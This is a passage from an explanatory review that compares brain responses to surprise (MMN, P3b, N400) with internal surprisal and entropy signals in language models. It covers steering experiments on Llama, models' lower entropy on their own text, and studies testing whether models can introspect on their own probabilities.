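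In a letter titled *Neural detection of complex sound sequences or of statistical regularities*, Naccache, King and colleagues (2015), members of the team behind the original test, objected that most of the coma results came from the first 250 milliseconds after the odd sound, before the P3b develops. The size of the MMN depends on how often an odd tone occurs in a block, so an early difference may reflect simple statistics rather than the rule. Their own data supported this. A program trained on groups that end in a change of tone, then tested on groups that do not (or the other way round), did much worse in the early period but just as well in the late one. The late activity apparently reflects the broken rule, whichever sounds break it.

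Naccache and colleagues also pointed out that the cooled patients had received a drug that paralyses muscles, so some might have been conscious but unable to move. This is a weaker argument, because if a P3b in an unresponsive patient always counts as a sign of hidden consciousness, no patient can be a counterexample. The argument from timing is easier to test, but according to Naccache and colleagues, the coma researchers declined to share the data needed to test it. In December 2024, several of the coma researchers published a plan to repeat the experiment with 30 patients. *Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma* (Pelentritou, Cataldi and colleagues, 2024), which sets out that plan, describes the debate as unresolved.

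Experiments on healthy people also raise the possibility that the P3b reflects what people do with a stimulus after becoming aware of it. Listeners who count rare groups are looking for them, and *Altered hierarchical auditory predictive processing after lesions to the orbitofrontal cortex* suggests that the P3b may come from finding a target rather than from the broken rule. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* describes experiments by Pitts and colleagues in which people responded to one type of stimulus and ignored another. The relevant type produced a strong P3b and the irrelevant type produced none, although people said afterwards that they had seen the irrelevant type. But they said so in a questionnaire after a block of 600 trials, so they were generalising from memory about stimuli that had not mattered to them.

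People may also see ignored stimuli less clearly, which could explain a missing P3b. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, confirmed that experience was degraded when people did not have to report what they saw. But they found that this did not affect the size of the P3b, which strengthens the case that the P3b comes after perception.

Silverstein and colleagues claim that the P3b can occur without awareness. They showed people rare and frequent words, hidden by a mask, and found a P3b to the rare ones. A reply, *Why the P3b is still a plausible correlate of conscious access*, notes that the experimenters had told participants there was a hidden word and urged them to keep attending. The participants performed at chance when asked to detect the words, but they took that test after the main experiment, so it is indirect evidence of what they had seen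 during it.

*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) describes the most useful experiment for separating awareness from report. Twenty people heard vowels in noise, some easy to hear and others near the limit of hearing. If awareness grew gradually with loudness, a vowel near the limit would produce moderate brain activity each time. If awareness were all or nothing, the same vowel would produce strong activity on some trials and almost none on others, so the activity would vary most near the limit. From about 250 to 300 milliseconds on, the recordings fitted the all-or-nothing pattern, even when the listeners had no task involving the vowels. This late activity also predicted what people said they were conscious of when the experimenters interrupted them at random. It came from much the same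 brain networks as when listeners had to report what they heard, except for frontal areas involved in executive functions. Late, sustained activity may therefore accompany awareness without any report, even if the P3b that people produce while counting is due in large part to the counting.

### Words, surprisal and the N400

If someone reads "She stirred her coffee with a curtain", the last word evokes a larger negative voltage in the brain than "spoon" would, peaking about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. This response is called the N400. All meaningful words can produce it, not just errors, and it is smaller for words that are common or fit the context. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* outlines two main explanations. The N400 may reflect the effort of fitting a word into its context, or how little the context had already activated the word's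 meaning.

Surprisal from language models predicts the size of the N400 fairly well. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to calculate the surprisal of words, and compared it with a measure of how similar each word's meaning was to its context. Surprisal accounted for several N400 effects. The relationship is not quite proportional. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* tested six datasets and reports that a curve that flattens as surprisal rises fitted the N400 substantially better than a straight line on three of them, while the straight line was better on only one. On such a curve, a rise in surprisal from 2 to 4 nats adds more to the N400 than a rise from 8 to 10.

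Surprisal does not always predict the brain's response accurately. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* cites work in which surprisal overestimated the response in some cases and underestimated it in others, including sentences with grammatical anomalies and sentences that depend on knowing how events usually unfold. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures Only if Enriched by an Agent Preference Principle* reports that, for sentences in which readers must work out who did what to whom, surprisal predicted the response only after researchers added a preference for taking a noun as the one who acts. Readers seem to have expectations that word statistics do not fully capture.

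Whether the N400 requires awareness is also unsettled. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* describes a typical experiment, in which a word flashes up for 33.5 milliseconds with masks that prevent people from identifying it. A visible word follows, and researchers check whether it produces a smaller N400 when it is related to the hidden word. *Event-Related Potential Evidence for Two Functionally Dissociable Sources of Semantic Effects in the Attentional Blink* reports that some studies found this effect only when people could clearly see the earlier word, while others found it with masked words too. The positive results show that an unseen word can change what the brain expects, but not that the brain registers an unseen word as odd, because the word that produces the N400 is visible.

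A closer test measures the brain's response to the missed item itself. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream, they often miss the second if it comes soon after the first, which is called the attentional blink. Guida, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*, found a reduced N400 effect during the attentional blink, though they used pictures of scenes, not words.

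### What carries over to language models

The most useful part to borrow is the design that separates two kinds of violation. Most odd words in a model's answer are violations of both kinds, like AAAAB in a block of AAAAA. For example, "wrong" after "You're absolutely" looks strange to any reader and also conflicts with what the model had computed. Giving a model the tone sequences as text would not separate the two kinds, because a transformer can process the whole block, and its surprisal at the fifth tone can already reflect the block's rule.

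A better experiment would use one word that looks odd but agrees with the model's stored earlier states, and another that reads naturally but conflicts with them. The model would be judging the text if it disowned only the first word, and using its stored states if it disowned only the second. In an ordinary run, the text determines those states, so experimenters have to alter the activations directly, as Lindsey did in his experiment with "bread", or compare models that make different predictions from the same text.

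A network might react to a word only because the word is new to the conversation, as adapted neurons react to a new tone. The aBaBB sequence in the sleep experiment suggests another control, which is to repeat a word that has already appeared several times at a point where the model expects a different one. The P3b dispute suggests that instructions could also confound the results. Telling a model to look for inserted words gives it a task similar to counting rare groups, and activity that appears only with that instruction may come from the search.

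Neuroscientists first identified the P3b in volunteers who could say what they had heard, and only then looked for it in patients. They could also wait to see whether a patient recovered. Researchers who study language models have no known case of awareness to start from, because there is no model that everyone agrees is aware of an odd word. They can't use a model's own statements as the standard either, because the experiments are meant to test whether those statements are reliable.

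Sergent's comparison can't be made with a language model either. A person may hear a faint vowel on one trial and miss the same vowel on the next, so researchers can compare brain activity between the two. A network with fixed weights has the same activations every time it processes the same text. Researchers might find activity in a network that spreads widely and persists, as late activity does in the brain, but they couldn't compare aware and unaware runs on the same text to check whether that activity was related to awareness.

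## A signal of surprise inside the network

Anyone who runs an open language model can read every activation, which is more access than neuroscientists get by recording faint voltages through the skull. Asvin G. and Lindsey used this access to look for a pattern that varies with how unexpected the latest token was, and to test whether it affects what the network predicts next. They worked mostly with Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released both as a base model and as an assistant (the Instruct version). Comparing the two let them distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

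### An ordered curve at layer 21

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, and each layer produces a list of 8,192 activations at every position in a text. Asvin G. and Lindsey took the lists from layer 21, sorted them into 20 or 40 bins by the surprisal of the token the network had just read, and averaged the lists within each bin. Averaging cancels most of what is particular to one word or topic and leaves what the positions in a bin have in common.

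The average activations formed a curve that ran from the lowest surprisal to the highest. If the activations had nothing to do with surprisal, the averages would fall in no particular order. Such a curve appeared for the base model on web pages and for the assistant model on its own answers. Sorting by other quantities, such as the entropy of the next prediction or a running average of recent entropy, also gave ordered curves.

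An ordered curve does not by itself show that the network compares tokens with an expectation. Rare words have high surprisal on average, and a network can recognise a rare word from the token alone, so the curve might only reflect word frequency. Comparing the same word in contexts where it is expected and unexpected would rule this out.

At layer 21, the network can't use the final probability it gave the token, because it computes that probability only after layer 80, and lower layers can't access the results of higher ones. It must use either an early estimate of the prediction or a separate measure of how well the token fits the text, and the curve is compatible with both explanations.

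### How one token changes the next prediction

Difficult text contains surprising tokens and also makes the next token hard to predict, so a simple correlation between surprisal and later entropy would prove little. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore held the context fixed. They ranked the possible next tokens by the network's probabilities, appended one of them, and measured the entropy of the prediction that followed. They repeated this from the same context for 20 ranks in all. In their published example, the most likely token was "were", "lived" also ranked high, and "built" was more surprising but still plausible. They tested the assistant model on 20 chat prompts and 50 passages of web text, and the base model on the same 50 passages.

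The results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

- **H** is the entropy of the prediction before the token is added.
- **S** is the surprisal of the added token, so (S − H)/H is its relative excess, which is zero for a token exactly as surprising as expected.
- **ΔH** is the entropy of the following prediction minus H, so ΔH/H is the proportional change in uncertainty.
- **a** is the sensitivity, or how strongly uncertainty responds to excess surprisal.
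- **β** is the proportional change that occurs even when the excess is zero.

The sensitivity was similar in all three conditions. β was close to zero on web text for both models, but strongly negative for the assistant model in chat.

The earlier example of "You're absolutely", where H is 0.33 nats, shows what this means. Below, a is 0.1 and β is either 0 or −0.3. These values are illustrative, not fitted.

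| Added token | Surprisal (nats) | Relative excess | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.11 | −0.68 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| correct | 2.31 | 5.99 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| wrong | 6.91 | 19.9 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

For "wrong" with β = 0, the proportional change is 0.1 × 19.9 = 1.99, so the entropy roughly triples, from 0.33 to 0.99 nats. With β = −0.3, the proportional change is 1.69 and the entropy rises to 0.89 nats.

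The three excesses average to zero when weighted by the tokens' probabilities, because entropy is the expected surprisal. If β is zero, entropy should therefore stay level on average while a model writes at temperature 1. With β at −0.3, entropy would fall by an average of 30% per token, leaving less than 3% after ten tokens, so a strongly negative β can't persist throughout an answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the chat condition at the end of the prompt, just before the answer starts. The first word of an answer often determines much of what follows, so some of the negative β may come from that position rather than from the chat format itself.

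Another weakness of the fit is that both sides of the equation are divided by H. A context with a very small H gives large values on both sides even if the surprisal and the later entropy are unrelated. Pooling many contexts can therefore make the line seem to fit better than it does within any one of them.

### Longer stretches of text

The equation also predicts how entropy should change over many tokens. At low temperature, a model mostly draws its most likely tokens, so surprisal stays below H on average and entropy should fall. At high temperature, entropy should rise. Asvin G. and Lindsey found both effects when the base model continued 20 web texts at each temperature. At temperature 1, entropy stayed roughly flat.

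Larger experiments did not find that flat line. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, generated 5,000 texts of up to 1,024 tokens for each combination of model and dataset, using four families of mostly base models. Entropy rose steadily as the texts grew longer, while the models' surprisal on human writing stayed level or fell slightly. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally draws a rare token, which becomes part of the context and disrupts its later predictions. This matches the direction of the effect that Asvin G. and Lindsey describe, but implies that the rises and falls don't cancel out. Twenty continuations may have been too few to reveal a slow rise.

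Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that entropy usually falls during generation, in both base models and assistants. Their sampling method probably explains the difference. It kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so the models never drew from the unlikely tail. The remaining tokens are less surprising on average than the full distribution, which by the equation should push entropy down. Yang and colleagues also temporarily reversed the fall by inserting unexpected text, which is independent evidence that surprise makes later predictions less certain.

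### Changing the signal directly

Entropy could rise after an odd word without any internal signal of surprise, because odd words make the rest of a text harder to predict for any reader, and a network could learn that separately for different kinds of word. To test whether the pattern at layer 21 matters, Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the activations without changing the text, a method called steering. They calculated the vector from the overall average to the average of one surprisal bin and added half of it to the activations in layers 0 to 39.

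Steering towards a high-surprisal bin raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards a low-surprisal bin reduced it. The reduction matters because random damage to a network could easily make its predictions less certain, but would be unlikely to make them more certain in an orderly way. The effect appeared with both the curve from the assistant's own answers and the curve from the base model.

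Asvin G. and Lindsey could read the network's own uncertainty from the entropy curve in its activations, but steering along that curve had almost no effect on the uncertainty. They steered the assistant model towards 20 entropy bins, from 0 to 0.93 nats. If the curve controlled the output, entropy should have moved by about 0.93 nats, but it moved by 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. The curve seems to reflect the network's uncertainty without controlling it. Steering along the surprisal curve over a comparable range changed the output entropy by about as much as the range itself.

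The two tests weren't perfectly matched. For the entropy curve, the researchers added one and a half times the vector but only in layers 4 to 20, so they could have missed an entropy representation that takes effect in later layers. Even so, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that the network uses everything a probe can decode.

### What post-training adds

The base model already has an ordered surprisal curve and about the same sensitivity to excess surprisal as the assistant model. Its entropy also falls at low sampling temperatures and rises at high ones. Pretraining alone is evidently enough to produce these effects. Post-training shifts β in chat and makes a model's predictions markedly more certain on text it wrote.

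Researchers already knew that assistants have lower entropy than base models. Asvin G. and Lindsey showed that this difference depends on the context. In simulated conversations with five assistant models, entropy was much lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. They then gave Llama its own answers to 20 questions, along with answers to the same questions from Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any chat format.

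The researchers ran each of the five models on the answers of all five, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, the other models should have had lower entropy on them than on their own. The pattern also held when all five models played a pirate or a scientist. The base version of Llama showed almost no drop in entropy on the answers of its assistant version.

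The advantage grows with size. Models with about 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights) had none, and those with about 70 billion had between 0.1 and 0.4 nats. The public training stages of OLMo 3 32B made it possible to follow the effect through training:

| Stage | What the stage trains on | Lower entropy on the model's own text? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Existing text | Essentially no |
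| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Only in the assistant's turn |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | In all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tasks whose answers a program can check | In all three, by a larger margin |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model was less certain about its own text than about other models' text when the text was outside the assistant's turn. It is also surprising that the supervised and preference stages both contributed to the effect, since neither requires a model to practise on answers it has just written. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training makes the model more confident in the assistant's role, so that more of its tokens have low surprisal, and that the response inherited from the base model then lowers the entropy further. They present this as a possibility and have no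 full account of the effect.

They call the effect implicit recognition of the model's own writing. A more modest explanation is that the style is familiar. Post-training makes one style of answer very likely, and the model's own answers fit that style most closely. Yang and colleagues provide some support for this. They express entropy as a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, which is e raised to the entropy in nats. Post-training cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of an answer from as many as 12 to about 1.2. Giving a base model a short opening in an assistant's style also lowered its branching factor sharply. The right style may therefore be enough to make the next tokens predictable, without any judgement about who wrote the text.

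Low entropy doesn't mark a text as the model's own. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, reports that Llama has very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet answers that it didn't write them when asked.

The activations provide better evidence that the network treats its own text differently. On web text, the assistant model's curves for most quantities point in roughly the same directions as the base model's. On the assistant's own answers, the directions are nearly unrelated. When Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced those answers with a small Qwen model's, keeping the assistant model and chat format fixed, the directions still differed almost as much. Format therefore can't explain this difference, but content might, because the small model's answers presumably also differed in quality and wording. Comparing answers from two outside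 models would show whether any change of author has the same effect.

Surprisal also changes as the network adapts to a passage. Asvin G. had Llama answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then gave it the same answers under an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the original instruction, but by the 80th token the gap had narrowed considerably. A long passage that doesn't fit its context therefore stands out most at its start, because the network soon predicts more of the same.

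### Other signals of error and confidence

Earlier work identified individual neurons that adjust a model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons increase the size of the activations in directions that barely affect the scores of individual tokens. A normalisation step then divides by that size, which shrinks all the scores together. This makes the probabilities more even but hardly changes their ranking, much like raising the temperature. When a text repeats itself, the neurons raise entropy, which limits the model's loss if it confidently expects a repetition that does not come.

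Entropy neurons regulate the next prediction rather than measure surprise at the last token. They sit in the final layer, where later positions can't use their output, so they can't contribute to a stored record of what the model expected. They may still affect how a model handles conflicting information. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues found in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context when it contradicts what a model learned in training, and that disabling them significantly changes the generated text.

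These neurons probably don't explain the effect of post-training either. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, in both. It concludes that these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence. That is slightly too strong, since neurons with the same weights can be more active in one model than in another, but the similarity suggests that the cause is elsewhere.

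*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different kind of prediction error. It identifies "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Their activity tracks how the model's chance of earning a reward, such as for solving a maths problem, changes from one token to the next. In one solution, a neuron in layer 5 spiked at about the 200th token, when the model derived a key conclusion, and its activity dropped after the 300th, when the model made a mistake. Surprisal doesn't measure whether a token helps the solution, harms it or has no effect, so a wrong digit that ruins the solution may still be quite predictable.

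A signal in the activations may also duplicate what a careful reader could get from the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. A probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a result to predict whether the result would be correct. It scored 0.758, where guessing scores 0.5. Simple surface features of the text scored 0.515, and a classifier based on word counts, which also had access to the question, scored 0.641. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so these figures are imprecise. A fine-tuned language model made better predictions from the text than these two methods, and across different questions the activations did not outperform every such text-based model. Some signal remained when the study compared two answers to the same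 question.

Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments on surprisal include no comparable test. Another model given the same text might identify the same tokens as unexpected, so the curve does not show that the signal contains anything that couldn't be inferred from the text.

### Why a signal is not a report

The steering results are good evidence for the second of the five claims, that the network carries a signal of a token's improbability. They also show that the network uses this signal when it makes its next prediction. They do not support the third claim, that the model can report the signal, because Asvin G. and Lindsey did not ask the model whether anything was odd. They measured the entropy of its output probabilities. A model can become less certain after "wrong" and still continue the sentence smoothly, without mentioning the mismatch.

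The signal might influence the model's reports indirectly, but the same paper found that the model's judgments about whether someone had prefilled its answer did not depend on the surprise and entropy patterns.

In another steering experiment, described in his paper on personas, Asvin G. showed Llama short summaries, half its own and half by people, and asked whether it had written them. Without steering, it gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the others. He then steered the early layers along a direction associated with the entropy of an upcoming prediction. Steering strongly towards low entropy raised the probability to about 0.99 for both kinds of summary, and steering strongly towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both. Patterns related to entropy can therefore change a model's answers about a text.

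But at either extreme, Llama's answers no longer distinguished its own summaries from human ones, so the steering had overridden its judgement. The location of the effect also fits poorly with the idea that Llama was reporting surprise at particular words. When Asvin G. steered only the tokens of the summary, pushing in either direction made Llama deny having written its own summaries, and neither direction made it claim human ones. Steering only the text before the summary had a much more regular effect, and a push towards low entropy raised the probability of "Me" for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Most of the influence came from a running average over the preceding context. That could make the model more likely to claim any text it reads next, without giving it information about which words in that text were unexpected.

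## Asking a model which word is likelier and comparing the answer with its own probabilities

To test whether a model can report what it expects, and not just respond to an internal signal of surprise, researchers can ask it which of two words is likelier to come next and compare its answer with the probabilities it gives those words. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did this with 21 open models. The models mostly answered sensibly, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of very similar models.

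### Two measurements of one preference

The direct measurement involves no question. The researchers give the model the start of a sentence, read off the probability of each candidate word, and take the difference in log probability:

ΔDirect = ln P(word 1) − ln P(word 2)

This equals the surprisal of word 2 minus the surprisal of word 1. For whole sentences, the formula uses the log probability of each sentence.

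For the other measurement, the researchers put the choice in a prompt, such as "Which word is a better continuation?", and compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". A model may favour one number whatever the options are, so they ask twice, swap the options and average the results:

ΔMeta = ½ × [(ln P("1") − ln P("2")) with word 1 as option 1 + (ln P("2") − ln P("1")) with word 1 as option 2]

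In an invented example, the item is "The baker took the bread out of the" and the candidates are "oven" and "drawer". If the model gives "oven" a probability of 0.6 and "drawer" 0.003, ΔDirect is ln 200, or 5.3 nats. If "oven" is option 1, the model might answer "1" with probability 0.9 and "2" with 0.1, a difference of 2.2 nats. With the options swapped, it might answer "2" with probability 0.6 and "1" with 0.4, a difference of 0.4 nats. ΔMeta is the average of the two differences, 1.3 nats. Averaging cancels the model's bias towards answering "1". A model that gave "1" a probability of 0.7 in both orders would have a ΔMeta of zero.

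Both measurements favour "oven", but 5.3 and 1.3 need not match, because choosing a number is a different task from continuing a sentence. Song and colleagues therefore compared the two measurements across many items. If a model's answers reflect its probabilities, items with a large ΔDirect should tend to have a large ΔMeta.

### Why the comparison needs a near twin

Any competent reader would choose "oven", so a match between a model's answers and its probabilities may only show that both reflect ordinary English. Comparing the answers with another model's probabilities helps, but it doesn't establish that the model uses its own probabilities to answer. Suppose Llama had been trained on more cookery books than Qwen. Those books would affect both Llama's probabilities and its answers, so its answers would match its own probabilities better than they matched Qwen's, even if it never used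 those probabilities when answering.

The best comparison is with a model that learned from the same data and differs only by chance, such as one trained from another random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). If a model's answers match the other model's probabilities as well as they match its own, they give no evidence of anything specific to the first model. Song and colleagues looked for a "same model effect", in which a model's answers match its own probabilities more closely than the similarity between models would explain.

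Their models ranged from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. The researchers sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related: the same model, seed variants, the base and assistant versions of one model, other members of one family, and unrelated models. They also measured similarity directly, as the correlation between two models' ΔDirect scores.

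Only OLMo 2 had seed variants, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each size had three versions trained on the same data in different orders, and a finished model with averaged weights. All of these were base models, so the strictest comparison does not cover assistants, in which post-training changes how a model responds to its own text.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

The grammar experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". Eight prompts asked about the pairs in different ways. Some asked which sentence was grammatical or acceptable, and one asked which the model was more likely to produce "as a large language model". All the models scored above chance, both when prompted and when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences. Models below 70 billion parameters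 did better on the probability comparison, and larger ones did better when prompted.

Agreement between the methods was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two methods with a low kappa can still give the same answer on most items. If each method picks the grammatical sentence 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of items by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to agreement on 86.5%. The methods mostly succeed on the same easy items, but the errors a model makes when asked don't reliably predict the errors in its probabilities.

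To test whether a model's answers track its own probabilities better than those of other models, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. It was not significantly higher than the correlation with the probabilities of a seed variant, a base or assistant counterpart, or another model in the same family. Only the correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was significantly lower, by about 0.03.

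### Expected and unexpected last words

The word-prediction experiment bears more directly on surprise. Each item had the start of a sentence and two possible last words of similar frequency, such as "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their", followed by "base" or "untrained". One thousand items came from Wikipedia, and another 1,000 came from news articles published after most of the models' training data ended. Another 1,000 were nonsense sentences, made by replacing every word in a news sentence with another of the same part of speech. The last 1,000 were random sequences of words.

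On text from Wikipedia and news, the models chose the real word nearly every time, both in their answers and in their probabilities. Nonsense and random words have no right answer, so they better test whether a model can report its own probabilities. If a model reliably named the word to which it gave the higher probability after "ani division good allay tolerant spite despite", knowledge of English would hardly explain its success.

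The results below are for the OLMo models alone. The baseline is the average correlation between one model's answers and the probabilities from the other OLMo models of both sizes.

| Items | Correlation with other OLMo models' probabilities | Change when the probabilities are the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs with disagreement | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
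| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. Across all 21 models, similarity strongly predicted how well one model's answers matched another's probabilities. A model's answers again matched its own probabilities no better than similarity would predict, including when the analysis was restricted to models with at least 70 billion parameters.

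### How much the missing effect rules out

The missing same-model effect is weaker evidence than it looks, as some algebra that isn't in the paper shows. Suppose a model had perfect access to its own probabilities, so that its answers reproduced them on every item. Its answers would then correlate at 1 with its own probabilities. If those probabilities correlated at 0.95 with a twin's, the answers would also correlate at 0.95 with the twin's. The gap of 0.05 would be entirely a difference in similarity, so a regression that controls for similarity would find no same-model effect despite the model's perfect access.

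Random error in the answers shrinks both correlations in proportion. If this error reduced the correlation with the model's own probabilities to 0.18, the correlation with the twin's probabilities would be 0.18 × 0.95, or 0.171. A comparison of so few OLMo models could easily miss a gap of 0.009. In the grammar experiment, the similarity between seed variants did not differ significantly from the perfect similarity of a model to itself, so there may be very little difference between these twins to detect.

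Unrelated models provide a better test. If answers came only from a model's own probabilities plus random error, their correlation with another model's probabilities would fall in proportion to the similarity between the two models. On the full set of grammar items, the fitted regression puts the correlation with a model's own probabilities at about 0.38. The correlation with an unrelated model at a similarity of 0.8 should then be 0.31, but the regression gives 0.39. The answers must draw on something the models share, such as general knowledge of grammar. For Wikipedia, the same calculation predicts 0.28, and the regression gives 0.32.

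For news, nonsense and random words, the regression is within about 0.02 of the prediction at that similarity, so those items can't distinguish between the explanations. The evidence against access is therefore weakest on the strangest text. Researchers could get a clearer result by predicting each answer from both the model's own ΔDirect and the twin's. If the model uses its own probabilities, adding its ΔDirect should give better predictions than using the twin's alone.

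### Models trained to predict themselves

In 2024, Binder and colleagues reported evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its output. They also trained other models on the same examples to predict the first model's answers. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the others did.

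Song and colleagues object that Binder's team didn't control for similarity between models beyond their shared training data. A reader makes the same point in a comment on *llms can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the experiment. If someone splits a dataset in two and fits a linear and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models may resemble each other most. Linear regression would then fit its own predictions best without being introspective.

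Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions, but he does not think it shows explicit awareness of their own processing. Singh and colleagues note that a fine-tuned model could also succeed by simulating its own response to the hypothetical prompt. It would then have privileged access without representing its own states as such. A model that encountered an unexpected word could learn from such a simulation that it would have written "right", but not that it had been about to write it.

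*Would this change your answer?* (2026) has since repeated the basic comparison, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. A model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model did. This result also complicates the similarity objection. Each model is more similar to itself than to a model from another family, so similarity alone should have given it some advantage in predicting itself. The advantage evidently depends on the task, and it may be too small to matter when the training examples are informative enough.

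The results of *Introspective Coupling*, a 2026 conference paper, are harder to explain by similarity alone. The paper trained models to explain the predictions of similar models and found that their explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the models they were trained to explain. When other training changed a model's behaviour at the same time, its explanations changed to match. This happened only if the explanations in the training data stayed close enough to the model's own behaviour. If a model had merely memorised its training examples, its explanations should have best fitted the model those examples described. However, the explanations are about behaviour, and they could follow a change in it because the explanations and the behaviour both come from the same altered knowledge.

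Some evidence for self-knowledge comes from models without special training. In one task, Naphade and colleagues asked recent models to predict a particular word among the first ten of an answer before writing any of it. Llama 3.3 70B did best, at 60.4%, ahead of newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at 42.6%. Across this and other tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. But neither study compared a model with a nearly identical one, and the second deliberately took its comparison explanations from other model families, so neither answers the similarity objection.

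Naphade and colleagues also suggest how self-prediction could arise. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. Without further training, it could then often say which word its answer would start with. Ordinary training on what to write after a question may therefore teach a model what to say when someone asks about that answer. The same learned association could produce both outputs, so the model would not need to inspect a prediction.

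### Whether the question is at fault

A model might have access to its probabilities and still give an answer that doesn't match them, because the question is about something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, includes the condition "under appropriate elicitation" in its hypothesis of privileged access. This condition makes a negative result hard to interpret, since someone can always propose a better prompt.

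Song and colleagues' prompts asked about different things. One prompt, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", asks for a judgement about English, which a model can get right while ignoring its own probabilities. Other prompts asked which word or sentence the model was more likely to produce. Agreement between the answers and the model's probabilities was low across the prompts, so wording can't be the whole explanation, though an assistant may still treat a question about what it is likely to produce as one about what it ought to write.

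A 2023 study by Hu and Levy, cited in *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), found that prompted judgements diverge more from measured probabilities as the prompt moves further from next-word prediction. Prompts can still be the better guide to what a model can do. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models draw the usual implications from words on a scale, such as "not all" from "some". Prompts generally gave higher accuracy than direct probabilities, but no wording was best for every model.

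*Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering a model's activations along emotional directions changed its numerical ratings of its own state as expected, but that asking for a rating disturbed the state. Asking which word is likelier could similarly change the model's expectations. The researchers measure ΔDirect without the question, but the model answers with the question in its context, so it could report its current expectation accurately and still disagree with ΔDirect.

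One way to avoid this problem is to observe a model's choices instead of asking it for a report. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests for animals into a game in which a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The model first sees how often the teammate is right. If it can use its own confidence, it should hand over the questions for which its probabilities were most spread out across the possible answers. Ackerman measured this spread as entropy in a separate test beforehand.

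In most of the models for which he had probabilities, entropy predicted the decision to pass. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, after controlling for variables including the question's length, its topic, and the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. Newer models generally did better. The models therefore seem able to use some signal related to their probabilities when making a decision, even if they can't describe it well.

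Ackerman's test also lacks a comparison with a nearly identical model, so another model's entropy might predict the decisions equally well. The test concerns uncertainty about an answer, and a model can be confident of a fact while giving a particular word for it a low probability. The signal may also depend on context, since when models chose to answer in the game, their answer differed from the one they gave in the earlier test nearly 30% of the time. GPT-5 tended not to pass questions on, which may have hidden any knowledge it had of its own confidence.

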